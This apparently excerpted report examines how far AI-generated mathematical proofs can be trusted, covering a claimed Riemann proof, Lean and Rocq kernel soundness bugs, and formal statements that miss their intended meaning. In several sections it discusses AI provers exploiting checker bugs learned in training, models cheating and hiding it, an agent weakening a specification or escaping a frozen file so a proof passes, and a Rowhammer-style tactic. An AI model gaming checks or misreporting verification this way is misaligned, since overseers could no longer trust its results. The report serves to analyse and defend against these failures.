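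Mathematicians also want to know how the proof works. thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces much of Alpöge's explanation. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved a similar statement for a simpler kind of number system. Roughly, to find an upper limit on the number N of solutions to an equation, Stepanov constructed a polynomial of degree D with a zero repeated m times at every solution. He made the zeros repeat by making the polynomial's derivatives zero at the same points. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so mN ≤ D and N ≤ D/m.

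Whole numbers have no derivatives, so this step has no obvious equivalent for the zeta function. Alpöge writes that he and Claude replaced it with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Each lift replaces one repeated zero. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which amazed him.

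The checkers examined none of this explanation. In a footnote, Alpöge warned that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". If he has misdescribed the argument, the theorem is still proved, but anyone who builds on his description may get nowhere. He expects mathematicians to simplify the proof greatly and says he intends to write it up properly himself. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who repeated the checks, has posted a draft exposition to help colleagues follow the methods.

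Three months earlier, an unreleased version of Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, up from the previous bound of 41.6%. That result came with a paper, so readers could check the argument and learn from it. Anthropic says that two of its mathematicians validated the paper and wrote a short note for experts, that two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined it, and that Claude also produced a formal proof. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

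A readable proof may also turn out to be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

Terence Tao of UCLA ranked the results announced that day by how "digested" they were. According to Torres, he put a readable proof about fluid flow at the most digested end and Alpöge's Lean code at the least. On a first look, Tao thought the code drew on much of the Langlands program, a web of conjectures and theorems that connects number theory with the study of symmetry.

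The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the institute requires that a solution appear in a qualifying publication, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. Even if a journal had published the proof in the week of its release, the institute could not have considered a prize before November 2028. Unlike Buzzard's questions, general acceptance depends on what mathematicians think of the proof, so no checker can settle it.

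### A counterexample with a short check

Alpöge had announced another result in July 2026, with a certificate a few lines long. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* describes how he posted on X that he had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns polynomial maps. These turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant is the factor by which such a map stretches or shrinks small volumes near a point, and it is negative if the map also produces a mirror image. The conjecture states that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. A map that sends two points to the same place can't be undone, so a polynomial map that does this and has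 a constant, nonzero determinant would be a counterexample.

To write the counterexample briefly, let u = 1 + xy and p = u²z + y²(4 + 3xy). The map sends (x, y, z) to (A, B, C), where

A = up  
B = y + 3xp  
C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

These two points have the same image:

| (x, y, z) | u | p | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | 1 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |

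In the second row, for example, B = −3/2 + 3·(1/2) = 0 and C = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Finding the determinant takes more algebra, and it helps to use p instead of z as the third variable. If x and y stay fixed, p changes u² times as fast as z, so the determinant we want is u² times the one for x, y and p. In these variables, C = (2x + x²y − x³p)/u². The derivatives of A with respect to x, y and p are yp, xp and u, and those of B are 3p, 1 and 3x. Let t = xy and q = x²p. Expanding the determinant along the row for C gives 1/u² times

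(2u − 3q)(3q − u) + 3q + 3q² − tq − 2(2 + t − q)(3q − t).

The first product is 9uq − 2u² − 9q². The last term, with its factor of −2, is −12q + 4t − 8tq + 2t² + 6q². The q² terms cancel because −9 + 3 + 6 = 0, and the q and tq terms cancel because u = 1 + t. This leaves −2u² + 4t + 2t², which equals −2. The determinant is therefore u²·(−2/u²) = −2. The division isn't allowed where u = 0, but the determinant is a polynomial, so if it equals −2 wherever u isn't zero, it equals −2 everywhere.

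This refutes the conjecture for three variables, and for any larger number, because a map can leave the extra variables unchanged. It doesn't settle the two-variable case.

The formula was far harder to find than to check. A Hacker News commenter recalled meeting a postdoc more than ten years earlier who was searching by computer for a counterexample among polynomials in about 16 variables. Fable 5's counterexample has degree 7 and only three variables. Anyone can check it with school algebra and some calculus, or with a computer algebra program, without trusting Lean, Anthropic or Alpöge. The check doesn't explain why such a map exists, but the formula is short enough for people to study directly, and Tao posted a summary within days.

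### The Yang–Mills claim

OpenAI has claimed a solution to the Yang–Mills problem, another of the Clay Institute's problems, but has kept its 1,147-page proof private. The problem asks for a rigorous construction of the quantum theories that physicists use to describe forces such as the one that holds atomic nuclei together. It also asks for a proof that the particles in these theories can't be arbitrarily light.

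Outsiders can't read the argument or run a checker on it, so none of Buzzard's questions has a public answer. Even if OpenAI has checked the proof thoroughly, others have only the company's word for it. The proof is much shorter than the written version of Alpöge's, and specialists could read 1,147 pages in months.

A company that wanted to keep its methods secret could in principle use cryptographic proofs like those in the previous section to show that it holds a formal proof accepted by a kernel, without revealing that proof. It would have to publish the formal statement, and experts would have to agree that this was the Yang–Mills problem. Agreement would be much harder to reach than for the Riemann hypothesis, because physicists' quantum theories still lack a settled mathematical definition like the zeta function's.

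## Errors in the checkers themselves

Four months before the Riemann proof appeared, two Lean kernels accepted an incorrect disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, the procedure gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Collatz conjectured that it reaches 1 from every starting number, and nobody has proved or refuted this.

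### The Collatz "disproof"

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. It contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, which should be unprovable. Every statement follows from `False`, so the same method could have proved any statement, including the Collatz conjecture itself. Gopinathan reported the fault as issue 14576. Lean's developers proposed a fix an hour later and released it the same day in version 4.32.2. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, reproduces at length the postmortem they later wrote.

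The fault was in the kernel's code for nested inductive types, such as a tree defined by a list of smaller trees. The developers describe it as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Ordinary proofs would not have triggered it, because Lean's elaborator rejects the faulty definition. Only a program that sends definitions straight to the kernel could exploit it.

Nanoda, the independent checker written in Rust, had accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug. Kumar's copy was a week old, and nanoda's developer had already fixed the bug after a report from Jeremy Chen. An up-to-date copy would have correctly rejected the disproof on 25 July. In the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.32.2, the developers therefore urged anyone who checks possibly dishonest proofs to update nanoda as well. The kernel lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because its code for inductive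 types is translated from the official code.

According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), people who reviewed the disproof could tell that it was a cheat, and so could Claude. The bug was real, but Kumar had a commercial reason to discredit an unverified kernel. He had used the disproof to publicise his company, which relies on Candle, a proof checker that he helped to write and verify.

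### Other faults found in 2026

In early 2026, researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for bugs in proof kernels. They found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq's kernel and none in Lean's official one. They cautioned that this was only weak evidence that Lean's kernel was safer, because experts had not helped equally with the two searches. By the summer, people using newer models had found faults in Lean's kernel too.

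The first of the two July faults, which Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol, let a hostile program running alongside the kernel get a false theorem accepted. The Lean (2026) notes for version 4.32.1 play down the danger, because a program in that position already had cruder ways to cheat. The Lean (2026) notes for version 4.33.0 list twelve changes to make the kernel safer and describe five as fixes for soundness bugs, including the two from July.

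| Fixed in | Where the fault was | Could a false proof get past comparator? |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (22 July) | Kernel | No |
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | Kernel (the Collatz case) | Yes |
| 4.33.0 (10 August) | Kernel and module system, three bugs | Yes, with one of the three |
| After 4.33.0 | Kernel | Yes |
| 4.34.0-rc1 | Compiled code outside the kernel | No, unless the user allows an extra axiom |

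The fault in the fourth row comes from Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, which contains another proof of `False`. The official kernel accepted this proof in versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0, so none of the repairs of July and early August fixed the fault. Kernels that independently derived the relevant part of the definition rejected the proof.

The last row is the flaw that the security company Trail of Bits described in September in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. While trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, its researchers found a function for extracting part of a text whose logical definition and compiled code disagreed. When asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. A proof that used both results could conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one,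 and from there prove anything. The researchers used this to “prove” Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, which Lean's editor marked with blue ticks.

Lean's developers fixed the memory fault within about three hours of the report and the disagreement between the two versions within five days. The kernel was not at fault, because it had accepted the compiled result as an axiom, which `#print axioms` listed after the three standard ones. Geoffrey Irving had found a similar disagreement in October 2025. For the same expression, the kernel calculated 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 and the compiled code returned 1.

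Rocq's users have a similar command, `Print Assumptions`, but it can miss a fault in the kernel. In August 2026 OSV's *CVE-2026-72714*, an entry in a public database of security flaws, recorded a way to prove `False` in Rocq without any axioms. `Print Assumptions` listed no assumptions for the proof. The entry gave no fix, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) shows that Fedora, a Linux distribution, closed its report on 6 October with packages of Rocq 9.3.0. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes another fault that the command misses, though a separate program, coqchk, rejects the file.

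The Coq developers keep a public list of critical bugs that goes back to version 8.0 and includes some they haven't fixed. On Machine Logic, Paulson declined to gloat over Lean because people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

### Why two checkers are weaker than they look

The usual advice is to run a second kernel. Let p be the probability that a kernel accepts a particular wrong proof. If two kernels fail independently, both accept it with probability

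p · p = p².

If each of two kernels has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a given faulty proof, and their errors are independent, the chance that both accept it is 1 in a million. This is a reasonable estimate for honest mistakes, because a mathematician's slip or a bug in a tactic has no connection with the bugs in either kernel.

If the two kernels' errors are not independent, the probability that both wrongly accept a proof is p · r, where p is the probability that the first wrongly accepts it and r is the probability that the second then accepts it too. If the second kernel contains a copy of the first one's mistake, r is close to 1 and the second check adds almost nothing. This happened with lean4lean in the Collatz case.

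A producer that searches for accepted proofs breaks the calculation even if the kernels have nothing in common. As with repeated attempts against Freivalds' test, the risk grows with the number of tries. If an AI system makes N independent attempts, the probability that at least one wrong proof gets past both kernels is

1 − (1 − p²)^N.

For p = 1/1,000 and a million attempts, this is about 63%.

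A system that learns from its attempts can fool both kernels in far fewer attempts than blind search. It needs about 1,000 attempts to find a proof that fools the first kernel. It can then try variants that exploit the same bug on the second kernel, which takes about another 1,000 attempts. The total is about 2/p, or 2,000 attempts, compared with about 1/p², or a million, for blind search. With five kernels, the totals are about 5,000 and 10¹⁵.

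These figures assume that the variants still pass the earlier kernels and that one proof can exploit all the bugs together, which won't always be possible. Kumar's disproof did exploit two unrelated bugs in two separately written kernels.

If the producer searches persistently for bugs, p matters less than whether each kernel has a usable bug. The user accepts a proof only if every kernel does, so one sound kernel stops every false proof, however long the search. Let q be the probability that a kernel currently has a bug the producer can find and use. If such bugs occur independently across k kernels, the probability that every kernel has one is q^k. The probability that a false proof can pass all of them is at most q^k, because the bugs may not work together in one proof. If q were 1/2, this limit would be 1/4 for two kernels and 1/32 for five. Adding kernels helps much less than p² suggests,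 because q can be far larger than p. The official kernel had a usable bug in every version that the arena's test names from 4.28.0 to 4.33.0.

Bugs in different kernels may also be found at about the same time. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the nanoda bug and the Lean bug surfaced within a week of each other, but couldn't rule out that his model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that models had just become good enough to find such bugs. If so, a new model could find bugs in several kernels in the same month, before anyone has fixed them.

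Reinforcement learning with a proof checker rewards whatever the checker accepts, so a producer can learn to exploit a bug in the checker without intending to deceive. In the *Lean soundness bug* post, Max points out that OpenAI has reported several soundness bugs to Lean's developers. He says it is unclear whether its researchers found them all on purpose or whether some turned up when models cheated in training.

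A producer can tailor a false proof only to checkers it has access to. A user could therefore withhold one kernel until the proof is final, just as a user of Freivalds' test hides the random vector. This is hard when the kernels are public, since a capable model can read the code and look for bugs without running it. But a company that trains a model on verdicts from Lean's official kernel could still keep another kernel out of training and use it only to audit the results. If the model learns to exploit a fault that only the official kernel has, the audit should expose it.

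### What the remedies can do

Independent kernels rejected the false proof that the official Lean kernel still accepted in version 4.33.0. According to the June 2026 Lean slides, disagreement between kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. It also shows developers where to look for them. But when Breitner launched his test site, he said in *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026) that there was little to rely on as a specification apart from the official kernel. Developers who copy its behaviour in a new kernel may therefore copy its mistakes.

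A check in another proof assistant is more independent, because the logic and the libraries differ as well. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked Alpöge's polynomial map in Isabelle/HOL on the day he announced it, after others had checked it in Lean. A proof of 17 million lines would be much harder to move to another proof assistant.

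A soundness proof for a checker covers every input, including any that an AI system might find later. Writing the proof can also expose bugs. The Collatz fault lay in nested inductive types, which are among the last parts of lean4lean that its developers haven't finished formalising, so the proof hadn't yet reached the code that failed.

In the arena's copy of 28 November 2026, con-leche gave no wrong verdicts, but it declined or didn't finish three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones, including the library for Amazon's Cedar. Declining is safe, but the user then has to turn to a kernel that has no soundness proof.

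By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean can't prove that its own full logic is consistent unless that logic is inconsistent. A proof in Lean that a kernel for the whole of Lean never accepts a proof of `False` therefore needs an extra assumption.

A related approach is to translate Lean's complicated definitions into simpler ones and check the translation with a kernel for a simpler logic. Breitner has begun this for inductive types. Like translation validation for compilers, this approach produces evidence for each file. It also allows the trusted kernel to be smaller.

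Checking an exported proof outside Lean would have stopped three of the five soundness bugs listed in the notes for version 4.33.0. It would have missed the other two because they survive in the exported file. The *Lean soundness bug* post calls for a verified sandbox for the step before the export, and cites this summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a reason not to assume that containment works.

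Anyone can also recheck an exported proof file later. When a kernel's developers fix a bug, users can run the new version on old proofs and withdraw any that fail. Someone has to keep the files and rerun the checks, but this takes little work compared with finding a proof.

Lean Kernel Arena, a public test suite, gives each checker 97 invalid proofs to reject and 150 valid ones to accept. It ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, so a checker that declines a test ranks above one that accepts an invalid proof. Version 4.35.0 of the official kernel judged all 247 proofs correctly. Nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof, and the worst accepted six. Early in the project, Breitner reported that writing tests had already helped uncover faults in the checkers lean4lean and nanoda.

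Another 30 tests have no expected outcome because either verdict seems acceptable. Kernels can disagree on these without either being unsound, so a user who sees a disagreement still needs an expert to judge whether it matters.

A test suite covers only the mistakes somebody has thought of. It could not have contained the Collatz proof before July, and developers can adjust a new kernel until it passes every published test. Breitner calls the arena one piece of the puzzle. It covers only exported files, so attacks on comparator, the sandbox or the elaborator need other tests.

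Lean's developers fixed the Collatz fault quickly, but users benefit only if they hear about the fix and update. Treating soundness bugs as security flaws helps inform them. The fault that Hulin found now has a number in the public list of security flaws, but sources differ on which Lean version fixed it. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72711* lists 4.32.2, while Lean's notes list 4.32.1.

### A bet on whether people would notice

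If every kernel fails, someone may still notice that a proof looks odd. *Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet on this between Max and a co-author. Max wins if, within a year, somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator and is wrong. At least two experienced Lean programmers must discuss the proof, and at least 48 hours must pass before anyone finds the flaw. A subtly wrong statement would count, as would a bug in Lean.

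Max expects training to produce models that cheat and hide it well. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean tools for Mathlib, also expects models to cheat, but thinks the community will catch them in time. Its members can safely examine the exported file with any number of programs. In the Collatz case, a simple test would have been enough, because the elaborator rejects the bad definition when it is written out as ordinary Lean code. Thomas also argues that the commands an attacker needs are unusual and easy to search for.

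Thomas's tests seem most persuasive for a short proof or one with a surprising conclusion. He himself worries about a small exploit in a very large file, and AI systems now write proofs that nobody reads. Those proofs have to be inspected automatically, and a model that learns which inspections people run could search for a way past them too. The bet doesn't cover flaws that nobody ever finds, so Thomas could win it even if an undetected false proof were circulating.

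### Compilers, runtimes and processors

Even a kernel with a soundness proof runs as machine code. Lean4lean and con-leche are written in Lean, so their users rely on Lean's compiler and runtime. A fuzzing test of lean-zip exposed a memory fault in the runtime. Trail of Bits found a case where compiled code disagreed with its own definition, and a flaw of this kind could make a correct checker accept a false proof. Running another kernel written in another language reduces this risk. The SAT certificate checker cake_lpr is verified down to its machine code, so its users don't have to trust the compiler.

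Faults in the processor or memory can also make a checker fail. In *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, a post to a security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) pointed out that formal proofs had not protected anyone from Spectre and Meltdown, because processors didn't behave as people's models of them assumed. Those two flaws leaked secret data, which would not by itself make a checker accept a false proof. But a fault like the one in the Pentium's division hardware, or a flipped bit in memory, could.

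The p² argument works well for chance faults of this kind, since a randomly flipped bit on one machine has nothing to do with the proof or with a second machine. Repeating the check on a different processor therefore protects well against them. Deliberate faults are different. Max mentions Rowhammer, in which a program flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, and imagines an innocent-looking tactic that uses it to corrupt the kernel's memory. Checking an exported file on a separate computer would block that attack, because the tactic never runs there.

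## Whether the certified statement is the one intended

Even if the kernel has no bugs, the processor makes no mistakes, and nobody has tampered with the files, the user still needs to know whether the statement the kernel accepted means what she asked. No checker can settle that, because the request exists only in ordinary language or in somebody's head. A person has to compare the two, and a mistake there can make a valid proof useless.

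### Statements that are true for the wrong reason

In 1948 Paul Erdős and Ernst Straus conjectured that for every whole number n from 2 upwards, 4/n is the sum of three fractions with numerator 1. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. The conjecture resisted proof for decades. Here is a natural way to write it in Lean:

```
theorem erdos_straus (n : ℕ) (hn : n ≥ 2) :
    ∃ x y z : ℕ, x > 0 ∧ y > 0 ∧ z > 0 ∧
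      4 / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z
```

This statement has a proof only a few lines long, even though it looks like the conjecture. All the variables are natural numbers, so Lean's division discards the remainder. If n is 5 or more, 4 / n is 0, and x = y = z = 2 works because 1 / 2 is also 0. For n = 2 the left side is 2, and 1, 1 and 2 work. For n = 3 and n = 4 it is 1, and 1, 2 and 2 work. Every kernel would accept the proof, and `#print axioms` would show nothing unusual. Writing `(4 : ℚ)` instead of `4` makes Lean use fractions and restores the conjecture.

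Contradictory hypotheses are another source of error. Someone who wants to assume that a sequence a is increasing might write `∀ i j, a i < a j` and forget the condition i < j. When i and j are both 0, this gives a 0 < a 0, which is impossible. No sequence satisfies the hypothesis, so any conclusion follows from it, including a 0 = 100. Logicians call such a theorem vacuously true. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, an online discussion among Lean users, warns that inconsistent assumptions can also appear earlier in the file, where someone who reads only the theorem may miss them.

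Mathlib defines x / 0 as 0, for the same reason that it gives the zeta function an artificial value at 1. Lean can therefore prove `∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0` by taking x = 0, although no such x exists in ordinary mathematics. The convention doesn't make Lean's logic contradictory, because rules such as x · (1/x) = 1 still require x ≠ 0. It misleads only readers who assume the division sign has its usual meaning.

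### Formal versions of the Millennium problems

Experts make similar mistakes with harder definitions. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* describes a public collection of formal statements of the Clay Institute's seven problems. A review in September 2026, to which Kevin Buzzard contributed, found several faults:

- **Hodge conjecture.** This concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations. The collection required each shape's points to match a certain set of maps one for one, and also to fit inside a projective space. If there is one such map, there are more of them than a projective space has points. Both conditions can hold only for a shape with no points, so the formal conjecture was vacuously true.
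- **Yang–Mills.** One axiom was contradictory, so no theory satisfied the definition. After the maintainers repaired it, a two-dimensional toy model could still satisfy the existence statement.
- **P versus NP.** Because of the way the file encoded certificates, every problem belonged to NP. That would have made P ≠ NP easy to prove, since some problems are certainly not in P.

The maintainers fixed the encoding of certificates. They now mark the Hodge and Yang–Mills statements as incomplete because Mathlib lacks much of the mathematics needed to state them faithfully.

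The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, led to a subtler trap. The Clay Institute's official description of the problem lists four statements and accepts a proof of any one. Under A and B, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly, with no outside force, keeps moving smoothly forever, either in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). Under C and D, a smooth outside force can make the smooth motion break down in those two settings.

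Proving "A or B or C or D", which seems a natural way to formalise the prize problem, takes no fluid dynamics. Either every unforced flow stays smooth, which is A, or some unforced flow breaks down, which is an example of C with a force of zero. (Rescaling the example covers fluids with other viscosities.) The prize is for finding out which statement holds, but a proof of the combined version only shows that at least one of them does. The maintainers removed this version in June 2026, but it returned in July and they removed it again in September.

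### Which Navier–Stokes problem OpenAI solved

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced a proof of C and D. An internal system had found a flow that starts at rest and, under a smooth force, has a speed that grows without bound in finite time while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the successful attempt, which ended 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

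C requires the force to be smooth, and without that condition it would be trivial. In a smooth flow, every term of the equations is smooth, so the force that balances them must be smooth too. A force with a sudden jump therefore has no smooth flow. A formal version that left out the condition would look almost the same as the right one, and a kernel would accept a very short proof of it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose method OpenAI's system built on, had already produced breakdowns with badly behaved forces. The remaining difficulty was to keep the force smooth.

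The public dispute was about whether C is the right problem. According to Scientific American, the Clay problem is solved as written, but many experts imagine it without a force, and some may say that OpenAI used a loophole. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, told Quanta that he was thrilled the problem was solved. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* took OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of doubt about the criteria. But OpenAI announced without qualification that the result resolves the prize problem.

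Fefferman's description explicitly includes C and D, so OpenAI has a strong case that it solved the official problem. The critics object that the official problem can be solved without answering what they most wanted to know, whether a fluid can break down without an external force. Comparing the Lean code with the Clay text can't settle that objection. Petrillo and Glimm (2026), in *The Positive Defect Problem*, confirm that A and B are still open and propose a target for anyone searching for an unforced breakdown.

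Their paper also shows how a true claim about Lean can cover less than a reader might expect. Every implication in the paper is a Lean theorem unless marked otherwise, but the Lean library contains no Navier–Stokes object, as the abstract states. Its theorems are about sequences and functions of real numbers. For example, one theorem is that if a quantity stays above B and below C/t^q until time t, then t is at most (C/B)^(1/q). The fluid equations enter only through the theorems' hypotheses, which come from the literature or are still unproved.

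### OpenAI's paper and its Lean proof

In October, Anders Hansen of Cambridge and two colleagues compared OpenAI's Lean code with the paper published alongside it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) starts with a small experiment. The three gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked for this argument in Lean, and the model returned a valid proof with the right factors. Lean confirmed the theorem, which is true, but the argument they had submitted was still wrong.

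This is expected when the only test of success is that Lean accepts the proof. The AI system uses the written proof as a guide and revises its Lean version until the kernel accepts it. It has to replace any written step that is wrong, and it may replace a correct step with an easier one.

Bastounis and colleagues found two such replacements in the Navier–Stokes proof. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns a function F on a torus (a square with its opposite edges joined) and an operation that reverses a certain derivative. According to the lemma, the first m + 4 derivatives of F limit the size of the first m derivatives of the result. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires the first m + 5 derivatives of F.

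The difference comes from a choice in the proof. F can be written as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of the waves falls at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)^(m+4). Taking m derivatives of the result uses up m of these powers and reversing the derivative uses up one, which leaves 1/(1 + |k|)³. In two dimensions, any power above 2 gives a finite total, so 3 is enough. The Lean proof uses a ready-made estimate with a power of 4, so it needs one more derivative of F.

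The other mismatch is in the part of the proof that rules out a second solution. A flow that breaks down isn't enough to prove C, because a smooth flow might also exist for the same start and force. As a step in showing that two solutions must coincide, both versions bound an integral that involves the difference in pressure. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference in velocity, while the Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place. The paper relies on a published theorem about certain operators, while the Lean proof avoids it by using an easier case and a different inequality.

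Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution of the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That explanation is plausible, but if it is right, Lean has checked only one of the proofs, and people are reading the other. OpenAI describes the contents of its code repository as formalisations of the paper's results, which appears to be true of the main theorem but not of every lemma.

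The mismatch hardly matters to anyone who only wants to know whether C is true, but it matters to mathematicians trying to learn from the paper. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is correct but find it very hard to follow. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said "the paper doesn't teach us much". A reader who gets stuck on Lemma 8.6 can't assume that Lean has verified it as written.

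Two mismatched estimates don't show that the proofs differ in their overall plan, although Bastounis and colleagues suspect there are more mismatches. They also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. That rules out a program that translates every possible text faithfully, but it matters little for a particular paper, whose author can explain what she meant.

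In Rute's discussion, Timothy Chow had already said he thought checking a Lean proof of a famous conjecture was manageable. But he thought an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches a lemma in a preprint, even with a cooperative author.

### How often the translation goes wrong

Researchers have measured the error rate mainly on benchmarks. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) re-examined a widely used set of 488 competition-style problems, each stated in English and in Lean. The two versions did not match for more than half of the problems. Some mismatches were outright errors, and others made the formal problem simpler than the original.

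They also tested AI systems on the whole task of reading a problem in English, translating it into a formal statement and proving it. Earlier papers had reported success rates of 97% for translation and 69% for proof. If those figures were right and the steps independent, the systems should have solved about 67% of the problems correctly. The best combination solved about 36%, and the best result on a corrected set of problems was 70%. The 97% figure had therefore greatly overstated how often the translated statement was the one intended.

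Software specifications have similar problems, which affected about a quarter of the successful solutions that Bursuc and colleagues inspected in their benchmark of verified programs. *Verina* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) asked models to write the specification as well as the program and the proof. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61% of the tasks but a sound and complete specification for only 51%. Newer models probably do better, but a correct program still doesn't show that the model has specified it correctly.

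### Specifications for software

A mathematician usually begins with a statement that others have already agreed on, while a programmer often has to invent one and may leave out something she takes for granted. The round-trip theorem for lean-zip, for example, doesn't require the program to use the zlib format.

Suppose a bank asks an AI agent for a verified function that takes money out of an account:

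```
def withdraw (balance amount : ℕ) : ℕ := balance - amount

theorem withdraw_ok (balance amount : ℕ) :
    withdraw balance amount + amount = balance
```

The theorem states that the new balance plus the amount withdrawn equals the old balance. It is false, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0. If a customer with 50 pounds withdraws 80, her new balance is 0, and 0 + 80 isn't 50. The failed proof exposed a real bug, since the function should refuse the withdrawal.

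An agent whose only instruction is to make the proof pass has easier options than fixing the function. It could change the conclusion to `withdraw balance amount = balance - amount`, which holds by definition. The specification would then only repeat the program, including its mistake. It could also add the hypothesis `amount ≤ balance`, which may be reasonable, but only if all the bank's code that calls `withdraw` checks the amount first. In either case the file compiles and the agent can truthfully report that it has verified the function.

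A specification can also be more than half as long as the program it describes. Klein and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that their operating-system kernel has 8,700 lines of C and an abstract specification of 4,900 lines in Isabelle. The specification is easier to understand than the code because it leaves out most of the details of how the kernel works, but someone who wants to know exactly what the developers proved still has to read it.

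### Defences

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who claim a proof, warns that a statement named `TheRiemannHypothesis` may not express the Riemann hypothesis. Someone can also redefine the natural numbers or their arithmetic so that a statement only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathlib includes statements of several famous problems that its maintainers have checked. For anything else, the checklist requires a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. Checking this can take a lot of work. In December 2025, Joseph Myers pointed out in Rute's discussion that Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems, needed over 4,000 lines of supporting files that weren't in Mathlib.

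**Frozen specifications.** The user can keep the statement in a file that the agent can't change and check the finished proof against it with comparator. SafeVerify, an older tool that Rute recommended, does the same job. Either would catch the agent that rewrote `withdraw_ok`, provided the agent couldn't edit the user's file. That protection failed in tests of Philipp's verification farm. Freezing a specification also preserves its mistakes. If the bank had frozen the version that holds by definition, the faulty function would pass.

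**Tests of the specification.** A user can look for an example that satisfies all the hypotheses, which would expose the impossible "increasing" sequence. She can also try to prove the statement's negation, as Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) did with AI provers to discard false statements from their benchmark, *FormalMATH*. Trying to prove the negation won't catch statements that are too easy, but a famous conjecture that an ordinary prover settles in a few lines should arouse suspicion. For software, she can check whether the specification accepts programs she knows are wrong. The "compressor" that returns its input unchanged exposed the weakness of lean-zip's round-trip theorem in this way.

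The Millennium collection stores these tests as Lean proofs. One proof shows that the current Hodge statement is vacuously true, and it should stop compiling when somebody repairs the statement.

**Proofs of equivalence.** Two people can write the statement separately and prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. The Millennium collection proves that its version of the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Mathlib's. Suppose somebody formalises the Erdős–Straus conjecture with real fractions but forgets to require x, y and z to be positive. Since 1/0 is 0 in Lean, one or two fractions would be enough instead of three. A proof of equivalence shows that the omission is harmless, because 1/a can be split into 1/(2a) + 1/(2a).

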